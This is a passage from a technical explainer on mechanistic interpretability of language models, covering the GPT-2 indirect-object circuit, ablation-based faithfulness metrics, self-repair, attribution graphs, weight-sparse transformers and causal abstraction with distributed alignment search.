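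| Class of head | What it does in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous token | Copies information about the first "John" to the next word, "went" |
| Duplicate token | At the second "John", signals that the name has occurred before, and where |
| Induction | Sends a similar signal, using what the previous-token heads copied |
| S-inhibition | Turns the name movers' attention away from "John" (S stands for "subject") |
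| Name mover | Copies the remaining name, "Mary", to the output |
| Negative name mover | Lowers the score of the name it attends to |
| Backup name mover | Copies "Mary" if the name movers are missing |

The experiments left in place the MLP layers, which are the ordinary layers of neurons between the attention layers. GPT-2 small can't do the task with only the first of these layers. So the circuit is 26 heads working with every MLP layer, and Wang and colleagues don't explain what those layers contribute.

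Patching showed that these heads matter, but assigning them roles took more specific experiments. The S-inhibition heads could be passing on the name to avoid or its position. Wang and colleagues wrote sentences that reversed one of these signals but not the other, and found that both had an effect but position mattered more. They then tested the duplicate-token and induction heads, which come earlier in the circuit. Patching in these heads' outputs from sentences with altered positions produced at least 88% of the drop in logit difference caused by patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. When the sentences changed the repeated name but kept its position, the figure was less than 8%. This is good evidence that the earlier heads pass on a position rather than a name, which ablating them could not have shown.

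If the model finds the answer by detecting which name repeats, as the explanation says, it should make more errors when both names repeat. Wang and colleagues also tested this prediction, by adding a sentence that names Mary again, such as "Mary had a good day", between the trip to the store and John's gift. GPT-2 small then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence named John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the extra length didn't cause the errors. Wang and colleagues point out that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit. They also found that the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary" in these sentences, which their explanation doesn't cover.

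### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To test a circuit as a whole, a researcher ablates everything outside it and runs what is left. Let M be the whole model, C the circuit, and F the average logit difference. Wang and colleagues measure faithfulness by the gap

|F(M) − F(C)|

which should be small. For their circuit it was 0.46, or 13% of 3.56, so they report that the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance. This is evidence of sufficiency: the 26 heads can do most of the task without the other heads.

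A circuit can be perfectly faithful and still leave out half of the mechanism. Suppose a model contains two separate circuits, C1 and C2, and gives the right answer if at least one of them works. C1 alone is faithful, but an explanation that mentions only C1 leaves out C2, which the model also uses. Removing C1 from both the proposed circuit and the full model exposes the omission. The proposed circuit is now empty and fails, while the model still succeeds because C2 works.

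Completeness generalises this test. Write C \ K for the circuit without some set of components K, and M \ K for the model without them. C is complete if, for every K inside C,

|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|

is small. In other words, the circuit and the model should respond alike to the same damage.

Minimality checks for passengers. For every component v in the circuit, there should be some set K of other components such that

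|F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)|

is large, so that removing v makes a difference at least once K has gone. Removing K first is important when components duplicate each other. In the model with two circuits, removing one component of C1 does nothing while C2 still works, but breaks the task once C2 has gone.

Nobody can test the circuit's completeness exhaustively, because its 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and whole classes of heads, and the circuit passed. They then searched step by step for the most damaging subsets and found some with a gap of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. (The faithfulness figure is also 87%, but this is a coincidence.) These subsets mixed heads from different classes and had no obvious interpretation. The minimality test went better, although some heads changed the logit difference by only about 1%.

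A simpler circuit, without the negative and backup name movers, had a faithfulness gap of only 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the fuller circuit. But testing random subsets was enough to show that the simpler circuit was incomplete. A researcher who chose between the two by faithfulness alone would have picked the worse explanation.

### Faithful under which ablation?

In these formulas, "removing" a component can mean different things. Zero ablation sets its activation to 0. Mean ablation replaces the activation with its average over a set of inputs, which keeps information common to all of them. Resample ablation replaces it with the component's activation on another input, as in activation patching.

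The XOR network shows how much this can matter. The path through h1 is a circuit for the first three rows of the table, and it gives the correct outputs, 0, 1 and 1, when h2 is set to zero. But the average of h2 over all four rows is 0.25, and setting h2 to that value subtracts 0.5 from each output, giving −0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. If we average over only the first three rows, the mean is 0, and the same circuit in the same network gives the correct outputs again.

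Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the indirect-object circuit with several such choices. They measured the circuit's logit difference as a percentage of the model's, which was 87% in the original study by Wang and colleagues. That study ablated nodes, so everything downstream received the changed activation. Ablating edges instead changes only what one component receives from another. Scores were substantially higher with this method, and the median was well over 100% when each word position had separate edges. Miller and colleagues find this worrying because Wang and colleagues had specified their circuit by its edges and positions, so this version of the test fits the original claim best. A score above 100% means that the circuit gives the right name a larger advantage than the whole model does, so the circuit presumably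 leaves out something that reduces this advantage.

Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, though the difference wasn't statistically significant for edges. Ablating at every word position also lowered the score. The score also depended on the method of averaging. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2 / 2.25, or 89%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues used the first method, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher figures with the second.

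Scores varied widely between individual prompts even when the method stayed the same. A few reached tens of thousands of percent, because the formula divides by the model's own logit difference, which can be close to zero. The circuit therefore reproduces the model's average behaviour better than its behaviour on many single sentences. That may be enough to support an account of how the model usually does the task, but it is much weaker support for an explanation of any one output.

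The other circuits that Miller and colleagues tested were also sensitive to the ablation method. In one task, a model names which of three sports a famous athlete plays. Mean ablation of the entire model leaves accuracy near 33%, the level of guessing. Resample ablation reduces it to 0%, because the inserted activations come from an athlete in a different sport and favour a wrong answer.

Miller and colleagues argue against treating one of these ablations as correct and the others as mistakes. Their example is a tiny transformer that other researchers had compiled from a program, so its algorithm is known. One of its edges carries only the position of each token, which is the same on every input. The circuit can omit this edge under resample ablation, because the inserted activation has the same position information, but must include it under zero ablation. Earlier researchers had used the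 zero-ablation circuit as the right answer when they graded three automatic methods for finding circuits, and none of the methods fully recovered it. When Miller and colleagues graded edge-based versions of the methods against the resample-ablation circuit, all three recovered it exactly.

So what a faithfulness score measures depends partly on the ablation. For indirect objects, zero ablation tests whether the circuit includes everything the model needs, including whatever makes it output a name at all. Mean ablation keeps that context in place, so the score measures only how well the circuit accounts for the choice between the names. Both tests are reasonable, but a figure like 87% is hard to interpret unless the researcher says which of the two it comes from.

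### When the network compensates

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup name movers by accident. They ablated all three name movers at once, expecting the model to fail the task, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because eight other heads made up for the loss. Four of these closely resembled name movers even before the ablation. The other four behaved in various ways, including one that normally copied the subject of the clause.

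This is usually called self-repair. Wang and colleagues guessed that it came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it doesn't learn to rely on any one of them. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same kind of compensation between layers in language models trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, then found it in models of several families and sizes, on ordinary training text rather than one narrow task. The repair was usually partial, varied a lot between prompts, and sometimes exceeded the original effect.

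Rushing and Nanda identify two sources of compensation when a head is removed. One is the final normalisation step, which rescales the activations before the model scores tokens. If removing the head makes the total smaller, the rescaling enlarges what is left. The other is a small set of neurons whose outputs change and offset part of the removed head's contribution.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that the compensation is always present, as a fixed coefficient, and that an ablation only reveals it, although the word "repair" suggests something that switches on when damage occurs. As a made-up illustration, suppose component A has the value 1, a later component B computes 1 − 0.8·A, and the output is A + B. Normally B is 0.2 and the output is 1.2.

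Set A to 0: B = 1, so the output is 1

Set A to 0.5: B = 0.6, so the output is 1.1

A contributes 1 of the original 1.2, but removing it lowers the output by only 0.2. B follows the same rule throughout. On this view, zero, mean and resample ablation are the same intervention at different strengths, and each one's strength depends on the data. The evidence comes from four instruction-tuned models and the indirect-object circuit. If the claim is correct, it would also partly explain why ablation methods give different results.

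Self-repair limits what a test of necessity can show, because a component whose removal has little effect may still produce most of the behaviour in the undamaged network. Removing a component can also make it look more important than it is, as with the transistors that stopped Donkey Kong. Hu and colleagues give an example from zebra finches. Suddenly silencing one brain region disrupts a finch's song at once, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing had upset other circuits downstream, which made the region look more essential to singing than it was.

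Researchers can learn how a system is organised by comparing several interventions. Before a mouse makes a planned movement, a region in both halves of its brain shows preparatory activity. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to the expected pattern. When they silenced both sides, the pattern didn't recover before the movement was due. Hu and colleagues conclude that the two sides are partly redundant and that each can restore the other. The experimenters would have learned much less from silencing one side alone. Studying the backup heads requires the same kind of comparison, since their contribution shows up only after the name movers have been removed.

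### Attribution graphs

The indirect-object circuit took a lot of manual work, and its parts are whole attention heads, which can do many unrelated jobs. In March 2025 the AI company Anthropic published *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), which describes a method for building circuits from learned features instead. The first step is to train a transcoder, a network that imitates another model's MLP layers using features, only a few of which are active at a time. In their cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. Replacing the MLP layers with this transcoder gives a replacement model.

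The replacement model is far from exact. For an 18-layer test model, the replacement built with the largest transcoder (10 million features) had the same top choice for the next token as the original on 50% of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts where the original was correct with less than 80% confidence, so this figure excludes the easiest cases.

To study one prompt, they correct the replacement in two ways. At each layer they add an error term, which is whatever the features failed to reproduce:

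true MLP output = sum of the features' contributions + error

The corrected version also keeps the attention patterns and the normalisation fixed at their values from the original run. It reproduces every output score exactly, but only because it adds back all the differences from the original model, so the exact match is no evidence that the features are right. Nobody can interpret these differences, called error terms, and the explanation doesn't account for where they come from.

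With those parts frozen, the interactions between features become simple sums. An attribution graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs. The edge from feature s to feature t is a·w, where a is the activation of s and w is the weight between them. For example, a feature with activation 3 and weight 0.5 adds 1.5 to t's input, and one with activation 2 and weight −0.25 subtracts 0.5. With an error term of 0.2, the total input to t is 1.2. Full graphs can have millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune them, which typically removes about nine in ten nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%.

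#### The capital of the state containing Dallas

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model from 2024. One of its prompts is "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". The model might first identify the state and then its capital, or it might have memorised the link between Dallas and Austin.

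Lindsey and colleagues grouped related features by hand and labelled the groups. In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "say a capital" features to activate "say Austin". The graph also contains a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

A graph describes the corrected replacement, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by intervening on Haiku itself. When they set the "Dallas" features to a negative multiple of their normal value, the "Texas" features weakened, the "say a capital" features were largely unaffected, and Haiku named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made Haiku complete the sentence with something other than a capital. They also suppressed "Texas" and activated the "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and Haiku answered "Sacramento".

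The Sacramento result is the most convincing of these. Suppressing a feature can change an answer for many reasons, including general disruption, but it is hard to see why inserting the "California" features would produce the capital of California unless the model uses them to represent the state. The result supports the claim that these features have a causal role in the answer, and the method resembles the interchange interventions that researchers use to test whole algorithms. It doesn't show how much the two-step route contributes compared with the shortcut.

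Some of the agreement between graphs and interventions is automatic. The intervention technique holds features fixed up to a chosen layer, so effects on features before that layer must match the graph's direct effects. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output. Ameisen and colleagues add that they usually perturb whole groups of features, try several layers and report the one with the largest effect, which makes the test coarse.

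They also compared the corrected replacement with the original more systematically. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model. When they made the same change in both models, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction). The discrepancies grew from layer to layer, so short stretches of a graph are more reliable than long chains.

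#### Where the graphs fail

A method that freezes attention can't explain some parts of a model's behaviour. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that is active on the correct option, but it didn't show how the model had identified 1945 as correct. That step depends on where the attention heads attend, which the method takes as given. In another case, a disguised request to write malware, almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error terms, so the graph couldn't show where the model's refusal came from.

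A feature's label can also be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues first judged from text examples that one feature represented sums ending in 5. When they recorded its activity on every pair of two-digit numbers, they found that it in fact responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Most features have no complete list of inputs to check a label against.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say the published examples are successes, and that even these capture only a small part of what the model does. A good graph, with an intervention whose result matches it, is still evidence about the prompt it was made for. But the low success rate is a reason not to assume that similar graphs exist for everything else the model does.

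#### Newer transcoders

Two scores measure how much of a graph consists of error terms. Completeness (not the same as Wang and colleagues' criterion) is the share of the important nodes' input that comes from features or tokens. The replacement score is stricter and counts only influence that leads all the way back to the prompt. In a chain of three nodes, each getting 80% of its input from the node or token before it and 20% from errors, completeness is 80%, but the replacement score is 0.8³, or about 51%.

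*Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports an average replacement score of 0.617 and completeness of 0.902 over 100 prompts for its best design, compared with 0.577 and 0.894 for transcoders that each cover a single layer. Even with the best design, about 38% of the influence on the output still starts in error terms. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents an open software library for training transcoders, reports a replacement score of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 on GPT-2 and the small model Llama-3.2-1B. Scores depend on the model and the prompts, so the gap between the two papers doesn't show which transcoder is better.

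*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) questions how much such scores reveal. It classes the replacement score, despite its name, as a measure of how well a transcoder reconstructs the MLP layers' outputs. It separately compares the two models' predictions to measure whether the replacement model, run as a whole, behaves like the original. It also argues that many transcoder features are really neurons of the original model. If so, those features correspond to real parts of the network, but a researcher might have found them without a transcoder.

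### Training a network to have small circuits

Another approach is to train a network whose circuits are easy to find. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), from OpenAI, trained language models in which most weights have to be zero, so that each component connects to only a few others. It compared a sparse model with a dense (ordinary) one that predicted text about equally well. For each of several simple tasks, it pruned both models to find the smallest circuit that could do the task. The sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller on average. Circuits that had to be more accurate needed more edges.

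In the sparse model, these circuits could do the task alone, which is evidence that they are sufficient for it. Ablating their few nodes while leaving the rest of the model intact severely impaired performance, which is evidence that they are also necessary. A small circuit also makes it easier to work out what each part does.

By itself, though, a circuit in a sparse model is weak evidence of how an ordinary model does the same task. The two models have different weights, and the modular-addition networks showed that changing the architecture alone can alter how a network computes the same answers. Sparse training might favour methods that need few connections, while a dense model might combine thousands of small contributions. The ablations in the sparse model could all succeed even if the dense model used a different method.

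OpenAI's researchers connect a sparse model to an existing dense one using "bridges", linear maps that translate activations between the two models at each stage. They train the sparse model and the bridges together so that a calculation can switch from one model to the other and still predict text well. This shows that activations can be translated between the models, but not that the models compute them in the same way. A more direct test would change a feature in the sparse model, translate the change through a bridge, and check whether the dense model's output changes as the sparse circuit predicts.

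*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) looked at single weights instead of circuits. It examined a sparse model trained on code, a matched pair of sparse and dense models trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m, a small dense language model. A substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in the sparse models could be explained individually, but this wasn't true of the dense models. In a dense model, one weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each, so a description that fits it on one set of inputs may fail on another.

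## When does a network run the algorithm attributed to it?

Wang and colleagues mostly tested their explanation of the indirect-object circuit one part at a time. Causal abstraction tests a whole algorithm. Under this approach, a network implements an algorithm if interventions on the network have the effects that the algorithm predicts for matching interventions on the algorithm's variables.

### Two routes to one answer

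Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, treat the network and the algorithm as two causal models, each with a set of variables and a rule for calculating every variable from the others. The variables of the first XOR network are its inputs, h1, h2 and y. We can test it against the algorithm "OR and not AND":

OR = 1 if at least one input is on, otherwise 0

AND = 1 if both inputs are on, otherwise 0

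answer = 1 if OR is 1 and AND is 0, otherwise 0

An alignment between the two models gives each variable of the algorithm its own group of units, with no overlaps, and a rule for translating the units' values into the variable's value. It may leave some units out. Here we align h1 with OR and h2 with AND. An h1 of 0 translates to OR = 0, while 1 and 2 both translate to OR = 1. The value of h2 carries over unchanged. The output y counts as 1 if it is greater than 0.5 and as 0 otherwise.

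Write τ for the translation of the network's state and ω for the translation of an intervention. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every intervention I that has a translation,

τ(network after I) = algorithm after ω(I)

In other words, intervening and then translating gives the same result as translating and then intervening. Suppose the input is (0, 1) and we set h2 to 1. The network then has h1 = 1 and y = 1 − 2 = −1, which translates to OR = 1, AND = 1 and answer = 0. If we translate first, the intervention becomes "set AND to 1", and the algorithm gives the same three values.

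The translation of h1 discards the difference between 1 and 2. Geiger and colleagues show that three operations are enough to build any alignment of this kind: ignoring variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values of one variable. They connect merging values with Yablo's example of a pigeon that pecks at both crimson and scarlet.

### Sixteen swaps

In practice, researchers mostly use values that the network produces on some input. An interchange intervention runs the network on a base input but gives one component the value it has on a source input. This is activation patching, except that the researcher also makes the corresponding swap in the algorithm and compares the two answers. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the proportion of swaps after which the answers match. If the base and source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing and IIA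 is ordinary accuracy.

The XOR network has four inputs, so there are 16 pairs of base and source. Swapping h2 gives y = h1(base) − 2·h2(source). These are five of the pairs:

| Base | Source | h1 | h2 | y | Is y > 0.5? | Algorithm's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes (1) | 1 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | −1 | no (0) | 0 |
| (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | −2 | no (0) | 0 |
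| (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 2 | 0 | 2 | yes (1) | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 | no (0) | 0 |

The network matches the algorithm on all 16 pairs if we read the output as "y greater than 0.5", but on only 10, an IIA of 62.5%, if the raw value of y has to equal the algorithm's answer. We can't use the network's normal behaviour to choose between these readings, because without a swap y is always exactly 0 or 1 and the two readings agree.

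Even 62.5% overstates the agreement. In ten of the sixteen pairs, the base and source have the same h2, so the swap does nothing, and these are the ten that match. In the other six, the swap changes h2, and the raw value is wrong every time.

Both readings are valid. The threshold is suitable if we only want to know which of two answers the network gives, but if y fed into another layer, −2 and 0 might have different effects there. Geiger and colleagues' definition of approximate abstraction makes the choice explicit. Under it, the researcher must specify how to compare two results, how often to make each intervention, and how to summarise the comparisons. IIA is the version that scores each comparison by whether the outputs match and averages the scores.

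According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a perfect score means that all the interventions have the same effect in the network and the algorithm. However, a rival algorithm might also score perfectly.

The test can also distinguish networks with the same output table. The second XOR network, which computes |x1 − x2|, matches "OR and not AND" on only 10 of the 16 pairs when we align its h2 with AND, even with the threshold. No other alignment with its hidden layer could match all 16, because its hidden activations are the same for (0, 0) and (1, 1). Values patched in from either source must therefore have the same effect, but AND is 0 for the first and 1 for the second.

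### Variables spread over several units

In large networks, a variable often corresponds to a direction rather than a single unit. We can see the difference this makes by describing the first XOR network in new coordinates:

a = h1 − h2

b = h2

On all four inputs, a equals OR, b equals AND, and y = a − b. Swapping b while keeping a fixed changes both units, because h1 = a + b. For the base (1, 1) and the source (0, 1), a stays at 1 and b becomes 0, so y is 1 instead of the earlier 2. The raw value of y now matches the algorithm on 15 of the 16 pairs. The exception is the base (0, 0) with the source (1, 1), which gives −1 because it combines OR = 0 with AND = 1, a combination that no input can produce.

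*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced a method that searches for such coordinates, called distributed alignment search (DAS). *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes it as activation patching in a transformed set of coordinates, some of which hold the algorithm's variables while the rest hold whatever is irrelevant to them. It works as follows:

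1. Choose an algorithm, a layer of the network, and how many coordinates each variable gets.
2. Rotate the layer's activations to get new coordinates.
3. Run the network on a base and a source, copy the source's values for the chosen coordinates into the base run, rotate back, and finish the forward pass.
4. Make the same swap in the algorithm, and adjust the rotation slightly so that the network becomes more likely to give the algorithm's answer. The network's own weights stay the same.
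5. Repeat with many pairs, then measure IIA on pairs that weren't used in the search.

(Our a and b are not a rotation of h1 and h2, because their directions aren't at right angles, but some later versions of DAS allow any reversible linear map.) Boundless DAS, from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), also learns how many coordinates a variable needs.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) used DAS to search GPT-2 for a variable that records whether the repeated name in the indirect-object task comes first or second in the opening clause. A single direction in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, gave an IIA of 70%. The score was about 11% just before the layer where this direction appeared, 48% in the output of that layer's attention heads, and 69% after the layer. This suggests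 attention supplies most of the information about position, which fits Wang and colleagues' account of the S-inhibition heads.

No head in that layer scored above 0% on its own. Individual heads may still contribute, because IIA counts only swaps that change the top answer. A head that moves the scores only halfway towards the other name scores 0%.

A high score can also hide finer structure. In the original DAS study, researchers found a perfect alignment for lexical entailment, the relation between words such as "poodle" and "dog", where the first implies the second. On closer examination, they found that the representation could be split into separate representations of the two words. The network may therefore have stored the two words rather than the relation between them. The representation they found for simple equality, by contrast, could not be split into representations of the things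 being compared.

### A direction that works for the wrong reason

DAS looks for any direction that gives the right answers when patched, which might not be a direction that the network uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate the problem with a network that copies its input, x, to its output:

h1 = x, h2 = 0, h3 = x

y = 0·h1 + 2·h2 + 1·h3 = x

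Only h3 carries the signal. Changing h1 has no effect on the output, and h2 is always 0. Suppose the base is x = 1 and the source is x = 5. Patching h3 changes the output to 5, as it should. But we can also patch the direction halfway between h1 and h2, which means giving the base the source's average of the two units while keeping the difference between them. The average is 0.5 in the base and 2.5 in the source, so the patch adds 2 to each unit:

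Before: (h1, h2, h3) = (1, 0, 1), so y = 1

After: (h1, h2, h3) = (3, 2, 1), so y = 2·2 + 1 = 5

The output is again 5 because h1 provided information that it normally cannot pass on, and h2 provided a route to the output that the network normally does not use. The result looks as if the network had read the new input from h1 and h2. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

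They think they found a real case in a GPT-2 MLP layer that contributes almost nothing to the indirect-object circuit. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. At a 100% reduction, the two names are tied on average.

| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | 0% |
| A DAS direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
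| The same direction, without the part that later weights cancel out | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| A DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Patching one direction in the MLP layer had a much larger effect than patching the whole layer, which includes that direction. This is hard to explain if the direction shows what the layer normally does, but we would expect it from an illusion. Removing the part of the direction that couldn't affect the output by itself also eliminated most of the effect. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect in a comparable test.

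Wu and colleagues reply that the test also rejects explanations everyone would accept. In the copying network, they remove the part of h3 that the output weights cancel out and patch what is left. The output is then 1.8 instead of 5, so h3 looks like an illusion too. But the output is 1.8 only if the remaining direction is left at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues' patching formula requires a direction of length one, and rescaling to that length gives 5 again, both for h3 and for the mixture of h1 and h2. So the test doesn't distinguish the real carrier from the illusory one in this network. Makelov and colleagues themselves say that the distinction is artificial here, because rotating the hidden layer can swap the two directions. But they argue that in GPT-2 such a rotation would have to mix different components of the model.

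Wu and colleagues argue more generally that activations naturally vary in ways that later weights ignore. A direction that tracks a variable will therefore usually include some of this variation, and they do not consider this an illusion.

The two groups also disagree about how to interpret the 4.2% figure. Wu and colleagues see it as a failure to find any structure, since the model gets over 90% of these sentences right. They add that a fall in logit difference can be misleading. If the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components often contribute to one signal, and that three components that each moved the scores by half would together reliably change the answer.

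The problem is again how to read the output. The example with 0.505 doesn't describe GPT-2 very well, because on average the model gives the right name odds of more than 30 to 1. Reducing the logit difference by 46.7% lowers those odds to about six to one. Patching the MLP direction therefore has a substantial effect, but this is compatible with the claim that the network doesn't normally use that direction.

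### Aligning an algorithm with an untrained network

Rotations are a fairly restricted kind of map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any reversible function of a layer's activations. They proved that every algorithm for a task then aligns perfectly with every network that does the task, given five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed, as finite strings of text can.
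2. Different inputs have different activations at every layer.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it.
4. The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
5. The network gets the task right.

The second assumption means that a layer's activations uniquely identify the input. A flexible enough map can therefore use them to look up the input and assign the values that the algorithm's variables should have for it. When a swap creates a new combination of values, the third assumption guarantees that some setting of the layer's activations leads to the right answer, and the map can send the combination there. The map has to encode detailed information about the network, but it can do all this even if the network computes nothing like the algorithm.

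This result does not apply to the second XOR network, because (0, 0) and (1, 1) have the same hidden activations. But Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random weights almost certainly satisfy the second assumption, if we ignore rounding.

They also trained such maps, using small reversible neural networks in place of rotations. One task was hierarchical equality, in which a network receives two pairs of objects and outputs true if both pairs are equal or both are unequal. For example, (triangle, triangle, square, circle) is false, because only the first pair is equal. The obvious algorithm compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two results. With linear maps, this algorithm's IIA dropped in the third layer, which suggested that the two comparisons were easier to find earlier in the network. With non-linear maps, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer, so the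 evidence about location disappeared. The most complex map also reached over 80% IIA on a network with random weights.

Sutter and colleagues used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters for the indirect-object task. Their algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. The two smallest models never learn the task, but non-linear maps could still align the algorithm with them. With random weights, the alignment was perfect at every size. The largest model starts to learn the task only at around training step 3,000, yet the most complex map scored nearly 100% throughout training.

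The untrained models weren't running the algorithm, so much of their success on the swaps must have come from the map. One warning sign of this is an IIA far above the network's ordinary accuracy. The map can help only when something is swapped, because otherwise the map and its inverse cancel out.

In *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, Millière and Buckner compare probing a network to decoding ripples in a pond. If someone throws block letters into the pond, a good enough decoder might recover the word from the ripples, but that doesn't mean the pond represents the word. Interventions were meant to avoid this problem, but Sutter and colleagues' results show that it returns if the intervention goes through a powerful enough decoder.

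For hierarchical equality, an algorithm that copies the first object and does everything else in one step stayed near 50%, even with non-linear maps. Further experiments by Sutter and colleagues suggest that the maps were too small. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from a reasonable number of examples.

### Rocks, walls and WordStar

Philosophers had a similar argument decades earlier about what it takes for a physical object to run a program. As Shagrir recounts, Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton, a simple machine that moves between a fixed number of states. In 1992 John Searle claimed that the wall behind him was running WordStar, an early word processor.

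A simplified version of the argument uses a stone that warms in the sun from 10°C to 11°C and then to 12°C. On the input (1, 1), the XOR algorithm computes OR as 1, then AND as 1, then the answer as 0. If we label the three temperatures with these three steps, the stone has gone through every step of the algorithm. We could also have labelled them with the steps of any other three-step computation.

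Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replied that Putnam's argument fails but exposes the need for a better account of implementation. On his account, an object implements a program only if it would also have gone through the right states had the input or an earlier state been different. The labels on the stone don't specify what its temperature would have been if the input had been (0, 1), or how to set AND to 0 while leaving OR alone. An interchange intervention tests this sort of counterfactual claim, so causal abstraction already includes something like Chalmers's requirement.

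According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), it was widely presumed that causal and counterfactual requirements would be enough to block arguments like Putnam's. The paper treats the result about unrestricted maps as an even stronger triviality argument, because the alignments in that result do give the right answers under interventions. Matching counterfactuals therefore isn't enough to show that a system runs an algorithm if any translation is allowed. The result applies only to systems that already do the task and keep different inputs distinct, so it doesn't show that the stone or the wall runs one.

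Bishop (2002) argues in *Counterfactuals cannot count* that, over a finite period, every open physical system implements the trace of one particular run of a program. This claim is weaker than Putnam's and could be true without making circuit explanations trivial, because a trace records what happened on one input, whereas an algorithm must also cover other inputs and interventions. Shagrir raises a different difficulty for Chalmers, which is that one system can satisfy his conditions for several automata at once.

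### Limits on the map

The most common way to avoid trivial alignments is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. This assumes the linear representation hypothesis, that a network stores each variable along straight directions in its activations. Sutter and colleagues say recent studies have found variables stored in other ways, and a linear search may miss these. A method that assumes the hypothesis also can't easily test it. In the largest Pythia model, the linear map's score rose during training roughly in line with the model's accuracy, while the complex map's score was high from the start. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them towards the linear hypothesis, but that they can't justify the inference formally. Even the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy.

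Linear maps can also make a model seem to use a variable that it doesn't use. *Parasite Features* (2026) describes a hypothetical language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number, with an added neuron that has no effect on anything. Suppose this neuron records the subject's gender as 0 or 1, and a separate direction records whether the subject is plural. Patching the direction halfway between them, from a source with gender 1 into a base with gender 0 and the same number, adds 0.5 to both the neuron's value and the value along the plural direction. The subject's gender now seems to affect the verb, although the original model has no such connection. The method is much the same as in the copying network, so restricting the map to rotations doesn't prevent this.

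Another proposal is to prefer simple maps. As the largest Pythia model trained, simpler non-linear maps reached perfect scores on it, which is some evidence that simplicity matters. This approach assumes that networks store the variables they use in a simple form, and that researchers can agree on how to measure simplicity. Researchers had the same debate about probes. They suggested plotting a probe's accuracy against its complexity, or favouring probes with short descriptions, but Sutter and colleagues say the question was never settled. Nobody has a principled way to decide how much extra complexity in an alignment map a few more points of IIA would justify, either.

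In the older debate, the forum post *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* points out that one could match the steps of any computation to the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on. The numbers would then "implement" the computation, but only because the mapping lists all its steps. A minimum standard for an alignment map is therefore that it does not have to solve the task itself, since a map that does gives no information about how the network solves it.

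A third approach is to test the map on new inputs. This assumes that a variable the network really uses will work the same way on those inputs, and that a memorised map will not. Wu and colleagues criticise another of Makelov and colleagues' experiments on these grounds, because it trained a direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction might only make the model return the source's answer, so Wu and colleagues recommend training on many examples and testing on different ones.

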